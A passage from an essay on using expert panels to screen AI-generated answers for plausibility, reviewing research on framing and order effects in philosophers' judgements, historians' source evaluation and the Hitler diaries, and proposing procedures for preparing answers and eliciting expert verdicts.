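They also read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them, while Programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Another version described the same programmes by the number of people who would die. A similar pair of scenarios concerned a nuclear accident. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

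| Answer | Group | In one condition | In the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating for Push and Switch | All participants | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Same rating for Drop and Switch | All participants | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Same rating for both trolley cases | Professors specialising in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
| Same rating for both trolley cases | Other philosophers | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) |
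| Preference for the gamble | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Preference for the gamble | Non-philosophers | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Most of the order effect came from Switch. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating for Push changed by only 0.3. People who had just condemned the push apparently judged the switch more harshly to match, while people who had just accepted the switch still condemned the push.

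The framing effect was larger still. Philosophers' preference for the gamble differed by 47 percentage points between the two wordings. Each philosopher saw one wording first, so we can't tell who would have chosen differently under the other. But at least 47 in 100 would have, and more if the wording moved some of them in the opposite direction.

Philosophers did no better than the comparison group on either test, although the samples gave Schwitzgebel and Cushman a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference. The philosophers' best result was a slight trend towards smaller order effects in their ratings of the trolley cases, which could easily have been chance. In the table, ethics professors appear to do worse than their colleagues, but this could also be chance, because the comparison includes only 99 ethics professors and is one of many.

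Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to a different description of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds for the first one, compared with 49 for the other participants. They also gave the two cases the same rating less often (39% of the time, compared with 54%). Reflection changed people's answers, but it didn't reduce the effects of order or wording.

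Philosophers who already knew about the topics were not detectably less affected, and neither were those who claimed expertise or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. For trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 77% knew about the topic, 20% claimed expertise and 40% reported a stable opinion. For framing effects, the figures were 62%, 13% and 26%. Other professionals have done no better on the disease problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students.

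The results surprised the researchers, who wrote that they were still inclined to think such effects must disappear at some level of expertise. They wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, to change her mind about it depending on which case she saw first.

One of the most worrying results from 2012 didn't recur, as philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect at nearly the same rate whichever case came first (59% and 62%). Their views on a different principle did shift. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% thought that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way to help several others was better than doing it impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. There is therefore much better evidence that irrelevant factors influence philosophers' verdicts on particular cases than that such factors influence their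 principles.

### Objections to the experiments

The philosophers who changed their choice with the wording may not have been making a mistake. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "400 people will die" as meaning at least 400. If so, it could be rational to choose the certain option when the wording is about saving people and the gamble when it is about people dying. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that preferences moved towards an even split when a scenario came second, even though its words mean the same in either position. They also expect experts on framing effects to know that the numbers are supposed to be exact.

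Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that participants gave a verdict after each case, so the first case might have taught them something relevant to the second. Schwitzgebel replies that specialists are unlikely to learn anything about trolley problems from reading one more. He adds that the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect came after all the cases, so learning along the way can't explain an order effect there. But that effect didn't recur in 2015, which weakens this part of his reply.

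Horne and Livengood also point out that perception has order effects, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel agrees that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter. He estimates that the order of the cases shifted opinion by about 10 to 20 percentage points in every type of scenario he and Cushman had tried.

Horne and Livengood doubt that reading two short cases has any lasting influence on a philosopher's beliefs, and conclude that the effect is unlikely to matter outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel shares their doubt, but his worry is that a philosopher might be pushed one way today and the other way next week. In ordinary philosophy, colleagues and referees have years to notice this. A screen usually collects an expert's verdict only once, so his worry applies more strongly there.

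*How not to test for philosophical expertise* raises a different objection. Philosophers already know these cases, so Rini argues that they should simply remember what they think. Peter Singer has written for over forty years about whether we may spend money on ourselves while distant people starve, and she says it would be very strange if he had to work out his answer again each time someone asked. If philosophers only reported old opinions, the order of the cases couldn't affect their answers, whether or not they had any special skill. Order did affect their answers, and Rini thinks we need to explain why before drawing conclusions about expertise.

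Rini considers several possible explanations. Some participants might not really have been experts, or might have rushed through the survey without noticing that the cases were familiar. Others might never have formed a view. In a large survey that offered more than two answers, only 47.9% of philosophers chose a plain answer to the trolley problem. Rini thinks none of these explanations would count against philosophical expertise, because philosophers don't build theories on answers of this kind.

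The remaining explanation is that some philosophers' views change from one occasion to another. Rini thinks this threatens expertise only if they don't realise it, since philosophers who know they waver over a case can avoid relying on that case. She cites work by Jennifer Cole Wright in which non-philosophers' confidence predicted fairly well whether the order of cases would sway them.

The 2015 study was partly a response to an early version of Rini's argument. It found that philosophers who reported stable opinions were swayed as much as the rest, which poses a problem for her argument. She replies that few professionals like to call their opinions unstable, so their reports of stability may be weak evidence. She would like researchers to question the same philosophers at different times, ask how confident they are, and let them say they have no settled view.

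Rini also says that only a minority of philosophers seem to have been affected, but she calculates this from the difference between groups. Like the 47 points above, that difference gives only the minimum number who could have been affected.

Her argument is a reasonable defence of philosophy, but it gives much less support to a plausibility screen, which still counts the verdict of an expert who skims an answer or has never formed a view on its subject. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, also defends ethicists' use of thought experiments. He argues that the relevant skill lies in considering a scenario in its theoretical context and alongside other cases, so we shouldn't expect it to show in reactions to isolated cases. Someone organising a screen could accept this completely and conclude that they shouldn't collect isolated reactions.

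### Which other biases held up

Other researchers have looked for different irrelevant influences on judgement, with mixed results. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves, a tendency called actor-observer bias. They used a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a traveller arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to release nineteen if the traveller shoots one. The traveller was "you" for some participants and "Jim" for others.

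Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought that they themselves would be obliged to shoot, but 53% thought that Jim would be. Among 62 professional philosophers the pattern was reversed, at 36% for themselves and 9% for Jim. The researchers then asked 49 philosophers about a trolley case, and 89% thought it permissible to throw the switch themselves, compared with 64% for somebody called John. Earlier research had found the opposite pattern among undergraduates.

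These samples were small. If the 62 philosophers were split about evenly between the two versions, roughly eleven people agreed in one group and three in the other. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested the same bias in a much larger online study. They concluded that it probably doesn't exist in philosophers or lay people, and they mention another failed replication.

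Their study compared moral philosophers with lay people on five biases:

- *Saving or killing.* Carl can divert a shark from five swimmers by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. The question mentioned either saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman. This influenced lay people but had no significant effect on philosophers.
- *Prospect framing.* This was a version of the disease problem. It produced the largest effect in the study, and the only one in philosophers that met the researchers' strict statistical standard.
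- *Mental accounting.* People may treat the same loss or gain differently depending on how they group it with others. The effect appeared in both groups, but only by a weaker standard.
- *Decoy.* Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can change how people judge the others. This effect also appeared in both groups by the weaker standard.
- *Actor or observer.* There was no significant effect in either group.

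The average effect over the five scenarios was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The philosophers' clearest advantage was in the shark case. In reply to a reader, the researchers accepted that this result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects at once, though they would bet that it is real. They also point out that nobody could have predicted by reflection alone which biases philosophers would resist. This supports Egler and Ross's advice to judge philosophical expertise piece by piece.

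A second study by Tobia and colleagues seemed to show that the smell of a cleaning product affected philosophers' moral judgements. This would be a *priming* effect, in which something people barely notice in the background alters what they think. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) observes that researchers used to treat priming and framing effects together as evidence that judgements are easily swayed, and he thinks that only framing effects have turned out to be real. If he is right, an organiser should worry about how an answer is worded but not about background conditions such as smell.

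Personality may also matter. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz reported in 2011 that warmer, more outgoing people were more inclined to think free will compatible with determinism. This held after the researchers controlled for scores on a test of knowledge about the free will debate. Personality explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. But randomising the order in which experts see answers, or rewording those answers, wouldn't remove this influence, because it comes from the experts themselves.

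Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot came closer to the task of screening answers by asking academic philosophers and psychology students to rate the plausibility of short texts. They were studying a bias in which readers assume what a word usually implies even when the text uses it in a rarer sense. For instance, "sees" usually implies that something is in front of a person's eyes, but someone can "see" a difficulty without looking at anything. The philosophers were better than the students at applying concepts but about as susceptible to the bias. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* quotes the researchers as saying that the philosophers' advantages did not "render philosophers’ judgments appreciably more accurate."

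Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* (2023) describes a study that followed students through their philosophical education and found that their verdicts changed. The researchers think most of the changes came from students adopting the standard verdicts on famous cases, which many courses require them to know, and not from any new skill. They consider this explanation plausible but have not demonstrated it. It fits the suspicion that philosophers are reassured by agreement that their own training produced.

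However, some evidence suggests that philosophers reason unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did better than others on simple mathematical problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They also cite Deanna Kuhn, who found in 1991 that graduate students in philosophy were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than her comparison groups, which included schoolteachers. Evaluating an argument is closer to judging an AI essay than rating a trolley case is, but philosophers' skill at it evidently didn't stop the order and wording of cases from affecting their verdicts.

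In July, Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers for a new five-minute study of intuitions about thought experiments.

### How much intuitions vary between populations

If verdicts depend on where people grew up, a panel's decisions will depend on whom the organiser recruits. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that, in cases like the stopped clock, most of the Western students they asked said that the person does not know, while most of the East Asian students said that the person does. Several later attempts to replicate this result failed. Edouard Machery and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States about such cases, and most people in all four countries said that the person does not know.

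In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), Knobe argued that researchers had expected to find great variation but had mostly found the same patterns across cultures and other groups. Stich and Machery replied that his picture of the research was radically misleading, and pointed to many studies that do report demographic differences. In one such study, students considered a story in which Gödel stole the theorem for which he is famous, and the theorem is all most people associate with his name. American students were more likely than students in Hong Kong to say that these people mean the thief when they say "Gödel", rather than the unknown person who proved the theorem. Later studies have largely supported this difference.

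In his answer, Knobe distinguished differences in how many people give a particular verdict from differences in how verdicts change from case to case. Edmond Awad and colleagues, for example, studied 70,000 people in 42 countries. The proportion who accepted sacrificing one person varied a good deal between countries, but people in every country were more willing to accept flipping the switch than pushing someone off a footbridge.

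Both sides therefore have a point, and which point matters depends on the panel's task. If the experts only have to say which of two answers is more plausible, a shared pattern may be enough. If they have to pass or reject each answer, the level matters too, and a panel in Boston might pass an answer that an equally competent panel in Hong Kong would reject. Judgements can also differ within a profession, as Machery has found among philosophers from different subfields judging cases about the reference of names.

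### How historians judge documents and websites

Historians have performed well when judging historical documents. In 1991 the psychologist Sam Wineburg asked eight historians and eight secondary-school students to think aloud while reading documents about the fighting at Lexington that began the American Revolutionary War. Some of the historians specialised in quite different periods. The historians looked at who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. Trzoss and colleagues found this habit missing in language models.

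Wineburg and Sarah McGrew later ran a similar test with websites, watching ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates decide which to trust (*Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, 2019). In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, with tens of thousands of members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

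All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Half of the historians did too, and most of the others thought the two about equally reliable. Only a fifth of the students chose the Academy, and nearly two-thirds preferred the College.

The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and read it carefully, noticing its layout, references, official-looking logo and web address. The fact-checkers quickly left each site and opened new browser tabs to find out what other people said about the organisation. They looked through a page of search results before choosing a link. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. It gave the fact-checkers better answers in much less time.

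The samples were small, and fact-checkers do this for a living. But the historians' failure is instructive because they had the right question in mind, having been trained to ask who wrote a document and why. In an archive, they can often answer that from the document itself and what they already know about the period. A website's owners can write their own description of themselves, so reading the site closely gives the owners more chances to mislead the reader.

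A plausibility judgement is almost the opposite of lateral reading, since the expert looks only at the answer. Wineburg and McGrew's results suggest that even good historians should check other sources when the problem with a claim is where it comes from.

### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had about sixty volumes of Adolf Hitler's diaries. Its reporter Gerd Heidemann had bought them from Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia who had forged them. Newspapers abroad were competing for the rights, and *The Times* of London sent Hugh Trevor-Roper to examine the diaries in a bank vault in Zurich. Few people seemed better qualified, since he had investigated Hitler's death as an intelligence officer and become famous for his book *The Last Days of Hitler*.

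Trevor-Roper arrived expecting a forgery and left convinced that the diaries were real. According to Robert Harris's *Selling Hitler* (1986), he was swayed partly by the enormous amount of material, which included letters, drawings and other papers as well as the diaries. He reasoned that someone could forge a signature or a single document, but hardly a coherent archive covering decades. *Stern*'s people had also told him, wrongly, that tests had dated the paper to the right period, and that they knew the identity of the officer who had kept the diaries since the war. He spent only a few hours in the vault. By his own account he didn't read German easily, and the diaries were in an old-fashioned script that many Germans find difficult.

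He therefore based his verdict mainly on how coherent the collection was and on other people's assurances, and very little on what the diaries said. Handwriting experts had confirmed that the writing was Hitler's, but this was no real check because some of the samples they used for comparison were also Kujau's work.

Trevor-Roper declared the diaries genuine in *The Times* on 23 April. He was already having doubts by then, and when he pressed Heidemann about where the diaries had come from, Heidemann gave no satisfactory answer. Two days later, at *Stern*'s press conference in Hamburg, he said that the magazine's scoop had come at the expense of normal historical verification. On 6 May the West German Federal Archives announced that the diaries were forgeries. Forensic scientists had found a whitening agent in the paper and synthetic threads in the bindings, both of which came into use only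 after Hitler's death. Archivists found that Kujau had copied much of the text from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, including some of its mistakes.

We can't infer from one case how often historians make such errors, and people remember this one partly because Trevor-Roper was so distinguished. But it shows how an expert's overall impression can go wrong. He thought the archive was too large and coherent to be a forgery because he was used to a world in which forging on that scale took years of work. Kujau did it in a couple of years, apparently without much difficulty. An AI system can produce a long, coherent account in seconds, so historians can no longer treat length and coherence as strong evidence of honest work.

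### The ability these studies didn't test

None of these researchers gave experts a set of long answers, some sound and some defective, and counted how many each expert classified correctly. The experiments on philosophers measured how stable their verdicts were. Unstable verdicts must be wrong some of the time, but experts can also be consistently wrong, as the physicists of 1880 presumably would have been about the aether. Even if researchers had found that order and wording had no effect on philosophers' verdicts, an organiser still wouldn't know how many defective answers the philosophers would pass.

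These studies also asked participants for their own opinions, either on whether an action was good or bad or on which programme they would choose, and didn't test judgements of plausibility. An expert can find an answer plausible without agreeing with it. An ethicist whose rating of Switch moves from slightly good to slightly bad might find both positions plausible throughout, in which case the order effect wouldn't change her verdict when screening answers. Plausibility judgements may therefore be steadier than the opinions in these experiments. They could also be less steady, because "not unreasonable" is a vague standard that experts might apply more generously after reading something outlandish.

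Length could also help or hurt an expert's judgement. A trolley case is only a few sentences long, so the reader has little to go on except an immediate reaction. A two-thousand-word essay gives a philosopher premises to examine and a historian dates to question, so they can use the skills that Kuhn and Wineburg found. But it also gives a fluent writer, human or AI, more room to make a weak claim seem natural before the expert reaches it.

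Wineburg and McGrew did have a standard for a good answer, but their participants were judging the organisation behind a text. Someone who learns that a lobbying group runs a website has a reason to distrust everything on it, but a historian who knows that an AI system wrote an essay still knows very little about whether its account of the Naples revolt is sound.

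## Preparing the answers and questioning the experts

Most of the work in a plausibility screen comes before any expert reads an answer. If an organiser hands a historian a raw AI essay and asks what she thinks of it, her verdict will mix together the wrong dates, the smooth prose, her own opinions and the merits of the interpretation. Nobody will be able to separate these afterwards. An organiser can avoid most of the problem by working in this order:

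1. Check everything in the answer that ordinary research or logic can settle.
2. Choose experts by what they have worked on and which school of thought they belong to.
3. Hide where the answers came from, even out their style and length, and shuffle them.
4. Write an opposite answer for other experts to judge.
5. Collect each expert's verdict in private.
6. Let the experts discuss the answer, then collect their verdicts again.

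### Checking what doesn't need an expert's judgement

Using experts to catch wrong dates and false quotations is expensive and not very reliable. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which peer reviewers overlooked methodological flaws and statistical errors. A historian who does notice a wrong date may reject the whole account because of it, and the organiser then won't learn whether the interpretation was reasonable.

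Suppose a model is asked why Britain entered the war in August 1914 and produces this answer, invented for illustration:

> Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914, after German troops had entered Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed in 1839. The Triple Entente already obliged Britain to fight beside France. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the House of Commons on 3 August that the lamps were going out all over Europe. On 2 August the Conservative leaders had offered to support a war in a letter that did not mention Belgium, so Belgium cannot have decided the matter. It was chiefly a pretext, and the Cabinet went to war because it feared a Europe dominated by Germany. The invasion mattered because it gave hesitant Liberal ministers a respectable reason to stay in office.

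A research assistant could divide it up like this:

| Statement | How to settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain declared war on 4 August, after the invasion | A good chronology | Correct |
| The powers guaranteed Belgian neutrality in 1839 | The text of the treaty | Correct |
| The Triple Entente obliged Britain to fight | Grey's exchange of letters with the French ambassador in November 1912 | Wrong; the letters say that military talks between the two countries committed neither government to act |
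| Grey made the remark about the lamps in the Commons | The record of the debate, then Grey's memoirs | Wrong; Grey recalled making it to a friend |
| The Conservative letter did not mention Belgium | The text of the letter | Correct; it speaks of supporting France and Russia |
| "So Belgium cannot have decided the matter" | Logic | Doesn't follow; the Conservative leaders weren't in the Cabinet |
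| Fear of German domination moved the Cabinet | Expert judgement of motive | Open |
| Belgium was chiefly a pretext | Expert judgement of weight | Open |
| The invasion gave hesitant ministers a respectable reason to stay | Expert judgement of motive, with help from documents | Open |

The last statement can be only partly checked. Documents show that two ministers, John Morley and John Burns, left the government, and that two others resigned but changed their minds. The documents don't show whether the ministers who stayed wanted an excuse or had been persuaded. The assistant should put documents like these in a short evidence file for the experts, along with the results of the checks.

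The answer has failed as written, and the organiser should record that first. If the interpretation is still of interest, the assistant can correct the two errors, delete the invalid inference and send the experts the corrected version. But the assistant shouldn't replace the deleted inference with a better argument, because the experts would then be judging the assistant's work. If the corrected version passes, the organiser can't report that as a verdict on what the model originally wrote.

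### Choosing the panel

This panel needs historians who have worked on the Liberal Party before 1914 or on British diplomacy in the same period, and preferably some of each. "A historian of the First World War" is too broad a description, because the open statements are all about Asquith's ministers, and someone who has spent twenty years on trench warfare may never have read those ministers' letters and diaries.

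The panel also needs people who disagree about why Britain entered the war. Some historians think ministers cared most about the balance of power, and others think Belgium really changed Liberal minds. Niall Ferguson has stressed party politics, because ministers who resigned would have let the Conservatives in. A panel drawn from only one camp might accept its own account and call the others unreasonable. The organiser should therefore ask the experts for their views in advance and record these with their verdicts.

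Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that current advice is to use a panel of 4 to 10 people. With fewer than five, one unusual opinion can shift the result a lot, and above twelve, each extra person adds very little. They recommend recruiting a few spares in case people drop out. These figures come from research on averaging numerical estimates, so they're only a rough guide here.

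Fame is a poor basis for choosing experts. Hanea and colleagues say that neither credentials nor recommendations from peers predict how well people judge uncertain facts. Marcoci and colleagues would widen the pool of peer reviewers to include graduate students and researchers outside universities, partly because groups of lay people have predicted fairly well which scientific findings would hold up when someone repeated the study.

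That evidence doesn't carry over easily to 1914. A lay reader can learn to be suspicious of a surprising result from a small experiment, but has no obvious way of knowing what a Liberal minister would have feared. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) ran repliCATS, a large project in which groups of researchers predicted whether published findings would replicate. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, they say that the right balance between diversity and specialist knowledge is poorly understood. A sensible compromise is to require familiarity with the sources but not seniority, so a doctoral student who has just read Asquith's letters is a better choice than an eminent historian of the Somme.

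### Making the answers comparable

The organiser should hide which answers came from an AI system. An expert who knows may look harder for faults, or may be lenient because she is impressed that a machine could write the answer at all. Trevor-Roper's verdict on the Hitler diaries shows how much assurances about a text's origin can influence someone who is supposed to be judging its contents.

However, an expert who does not know that AI systems are involved may take fluent prose as a sign of careful research. To prevent this, the organiser can include both AI and human answers in the batch and tell the experts so at the start, without saying which are which. Asking the experts afterwards to guess whether an AI or a human wrote each answer will show whether they could tell them apart.

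Style needs similar treatment. Fraser and colleagues worried that participants' opinions of how a paper was written would affect their predictions, although a well-written paper's findings may not be reliable. An editor can make the answers about the same length and put them in plain prose without headings or bullet points. But editing can change the content. If the editor cuts "perhaps" from "Belgium was perhaps a pretext", the historian will judge a bolder claim than the model made. Even replacing "pretext" with "occasion" could matter, given how strongly wording affected philosophers' choices in the disease problem. A second person should therefore compare the claims in each edited answer with those in the original. If two wordings seem equally faithful, half the panel can see one and half the other.

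Each expert should get the answers in a different random order. Order will still affect their judgements, but it won't favour the same answer every time. Tiredness is also likely to be a problem, and random ordering spreads its effects across the answers. In the repliCATS workshops, groups took just under 30 minutes on average to assess a claim, and Hanea and colleagues pass on advice that 20 questions is a reasonable number for a day.

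### Showing other experts the opposite answer

A historian who accepts the account of Belgium as a pretext might have accepted any competent essay on the subject. To test this, the organiser can have someone write an equally well-argued answer that reaches the opposite conclusion, and show it to different experts chosen at random from the same panel. The experts need to be different because having just accepted one answer may influence how someone judges the other.

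The opposite answer must contradict the first. Suppose the first answer is that hesitant ministers needed a respectable reason to support the war, and the invasion of Belgium gave them one. A historian could accept this and also believe that Britain would have stayed out without the invasion, because the government might well have broken up if those ministers had lacked such a reason. A proper opposite would be that most ministers cared about Belgium for its own sake, and that its invasion was their real reason for supporting war.

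The two versions also have to be equally well argued, which is harder. The same editor should prepare both, making them the same length and giving them about the same amount of evidence. Somebody who doesn't know what the comparison is for can then judge which is better argued. If they clearly prefer one, the other needs more work.

If both answers pass, the verdicts give no reason to prefer either. This isn't necessarily a failure, because Baron's test allows contradictory answers to be plausible, and there may be two reasonable accounts of the Cabinet's motives. The organiser can then say that the pretext account is a respectable option. But publishing that account alone, with a note that historians found it plausible, would be misleading because they found its opposite plausible too.

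Another possible explanation is that these experts pass anything well written. The opposite-answer check can't rule this out by itself, so the organiser also needs seeded answers, including some that a careful expert should reject.

If only one answer passes, the result is more informative, but a small panel can produce it by luck. Suppose three of six historians would pass almost anything on this subject and the other three would pass almost nothing. If the organiser randomly assigns three historians to each answer, all three lenient ones will get the same answer one time in ten. The check therefore works better over a batch of answers than on a single answer. If both answers fail, their shared assumption may be at fault, since many historians would object to any account that picks out one motive for a Cabinet of about twenty people.

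### Wording the question

Imagine a historian who thinks that Belgium mattered a great deal to ministers, but who respects colleagues who call it a pretext. The organiser could ask her any of these questions about the 1914 answer:

- *Is it correct?* She says no, or that nobody can tell. The question asks for something that the evidence may not be able to settle, so she will probably fall back on her own opinion.
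- *Do you agree?* She says no. A survey of such answers would show how opinion is divided among historians, which is useful to know but isn't what the screen is for.
- *Would adopting this be unreasonable?* She says no, and this time her "no" is a pass.

Only the third question measures plausibility as Baron understands it. But it's easy to misread, because an expert who finds the answer plausible has to say "no". The organiser should print the choices as full sentences, such as "It would be unreasonable to adopt this account" and "It would not be unreasonable to adopt this account".

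"Unreasonable" is also vague. Fraser and colleagues found that participants could interpret key terms differently even when the project defined them, so they encouraged participants to write down their interpretations. Before the experts start, an organiser could show them Baron's white-lies example and explain that an ethicist who disagrees with the answer should still pass it.

It also helps to ask experts whether they agree with the answer, as a separate question after the verdict. Participants in the repliCATS project said whether an effect was plausible, yes or no, and separately estimated the probability that it would replicate. They also answered separate questions about the clarity and importance of the research, so that they could express these opinions without letting them affect their predictions. In a screen, separate questions also let the organiser compare an expert's verdicts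 with her opinions. If she passes exactly the answers she agrees with, she is probably ignoring the difference between plausibility and agreement, and the organiser should talk to her before using her verdicts.

Experts can rate each answer as clearly unreasonable, just unreasonable, just reasonable or clearly reasonable. These four options give the organiser the pass or fail decision they need and show which verdicts were close. Asking only for a pass or fail is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish a confident pass from a hesitant one. A scale from 1 to 10 does, but experts may not mean the same thing by a 6, and Marcoci and colleagues warn that numerical scores can look more precise than they are. The four options avoid most of these problems.

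This scale has no middle point, so experts need a way to abstain. Otherwise some will guess, and the organiser won't be able to tell their guesses from judgements. Experts who abstain should also say why. If the answer is outside their field, the organiser should find someone else, but if they can't tell what a paragraph claims, the answer needs editing or is defective. The organiser shouldn't count an abstention as a weak pass.

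Experience gives some support to these choices, but there is little direct evidence. Hanea and colleagues list the best question format among the things researchers still need to find out. An organiser with a large batch of answers should first try the wording on a few of them and ask the experts what they thought it meant.

### Before the analysis, after it, or both

Under Baron's procedure, the historian judging the 1914 answer would read it and the evidence file and think about both before giving her verdict. If the organiser can collect only one verdict, it should be the one given after this reflection, because Baron's case for the test depends on it.

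A verdict given before the analysis takes little of the expert's time, and she hasn't yet adopted the assistant's view of which documents matter. It may also make better use of skilled recognition, given that the dermatologists did worse with a list of signs. But fluent writing is more likely to sway an immediate verdict, and the expert may miss a difficulty she would have noticed with a relevant letter in front of her.

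Recording both verdicts separately lets the organiser see how often the analysis changes a verdict. If hardly any change over the first thirty answers, the organiser has some reason to use quick verdicts for the rest, but if many do, quick verdicts are a poor substitute for Baron's procedure on this material.

People like to be consistent, and Hanea and colleagues say that experts tend to hold on to their first judgement unless they hear good reasons to change it. An expert who has already called an answer reasonable may therefore read the evidence file less critically. To detect this, the organiser can ask half the experts for both verdicts and the other half for only the later one. If the later verdicts differ noticeably between the two halves, the early question is probably affecting them.

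The organiser should ask for reasons only after each verdict, because giving reasons first could change the verdict. The reasons show whether an expert rejected the interpretation or just disliked a phrase. They can be short. In a repliCATS study of 25 participants, the typical explanation for a prediction was about 22 words long.

### Verdicts before and after discussion

Experts know different things, so they can correct each other, but groups also have well-known problems. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, describe members who follow the most dogmatic or dominant person instead of the most knowledgeable, and who discuss what everybody already knows while keeping their own information to themselves. Researchers have developed *structured elicitation* methods to get the benefits of discussion while reducing these problems.

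Delphi is the oldest of these in wide use. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe it as a controlled exchange of information between anonymous panellists over several rounds. The panellists, who usually never meet, each give a judgement. A facilitator then tells them what the group thought, sometimes with reasons, and they may revise their judgements. This continues until the judgements change little, and the average from the last round becomes the group's answer.

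In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts also begin with private judgements, but then they talk and try to agree on a single answer that represents the group. The documentation on SHELF's website is meant to be detailed enough for an untrained facilitator to follow.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines features of both. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses everyone's estimates and reasons, which are shown without names. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. According to Hanea and colleagues, all the established methods require experts to give their first judgements privately and independently.

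Some of the best evidence on whether discussion helps comes from the repliCATS study just mentioned. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) put 25 participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, into five groups. Every group considered the same 25 published social science claims, which other researchers had already tried to replicate. Participants had about 15 minutes to read about each claim and estimate the probability that it had replicated, then about 15 minutes to discuss it before estimating again.

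Of the 625 pairs of estimates, 254 improved after discussion, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. On average, the estimates that improved moved 13 percentage points towards the correct answer, and those that got worse moved 11 points away from it. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate overall, but the average gain was modest. Wintle and colleagues measured error by squaring the gap between each estimate and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Individuals' scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25 before discussion, which reduced the average score by 0.03.

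The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its estimates without discussion. Participants also saw each other's estimates, and moving towards the group's average can make a person more accurate even if nobody says anything useful. Fraser and colleagues add that some participants may already have known how certain replications turned out, although facilitators asked anyone who was confident they knew a result to stay out of the discussion.

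Bolger and colleagues tested whether it matters how many other people's opinions someone sees before revising a forecast. Group size affected how likely people were to change their minds, but not how much their forecasts improved. This gives organisers little reason to hold discussions in large groups, which are harder to manage.

All of this evidence concerns questions with answers, and Hanea and colleagues restrict structured elicitation to questions that somebody could in principle verify. Nobody has shown that discussion improves plausibility judgements, and this would be difficult to show without something to measure the improvement against. Researchers have still used IDEA without an answer key. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants proposed emerging issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. They tried to agree on what the terms meant, but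 did not try to agree on the scores. This shows that the procedure is practical for such questions, but not that the second scores were better than the first.

Of these methods, IDEA fits a plausibility screen best. SHELF's search for agreement suits a group that has to produce one estimate of, say, the cost of a flood. But if historians still disagree about the Cabinet's motives, the organiser wants to know that too. IDEA's request for a lowest and highest plausible value along with a best estimate doesn't transfer well, because experts judging whether an account is reasonable aren't estimating a quantity.

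In the 1914 case, discussion might reveal that one historian took "pretext" to mean that ministers lied about caring for Belgium, while another took it to mean that Belgium alone wouldn't have led them to go to war. Several verdicts might change once everyone uses the same meaning. A historian might also mention a diary that the assistant missed. But the most confident person might talk the others into an error. The organiser should therefore never overwrite the first verdicts with the second, because the experts reached only the first independently.

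### A proposal for judging cultural interpretation

In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) propose a way of assessing AI interpretations of literature that resembles a plausibility screen in several respects. They start from the observation that two scholars can prefer different readings of a text while recognising that both are well supported.

One example comes from a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which the elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader could connect this to her poor health and approaching death, while another could see gentle comedy in the idea of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. A system that had to choose one correct label for the passage would discard a reading that may also be good.

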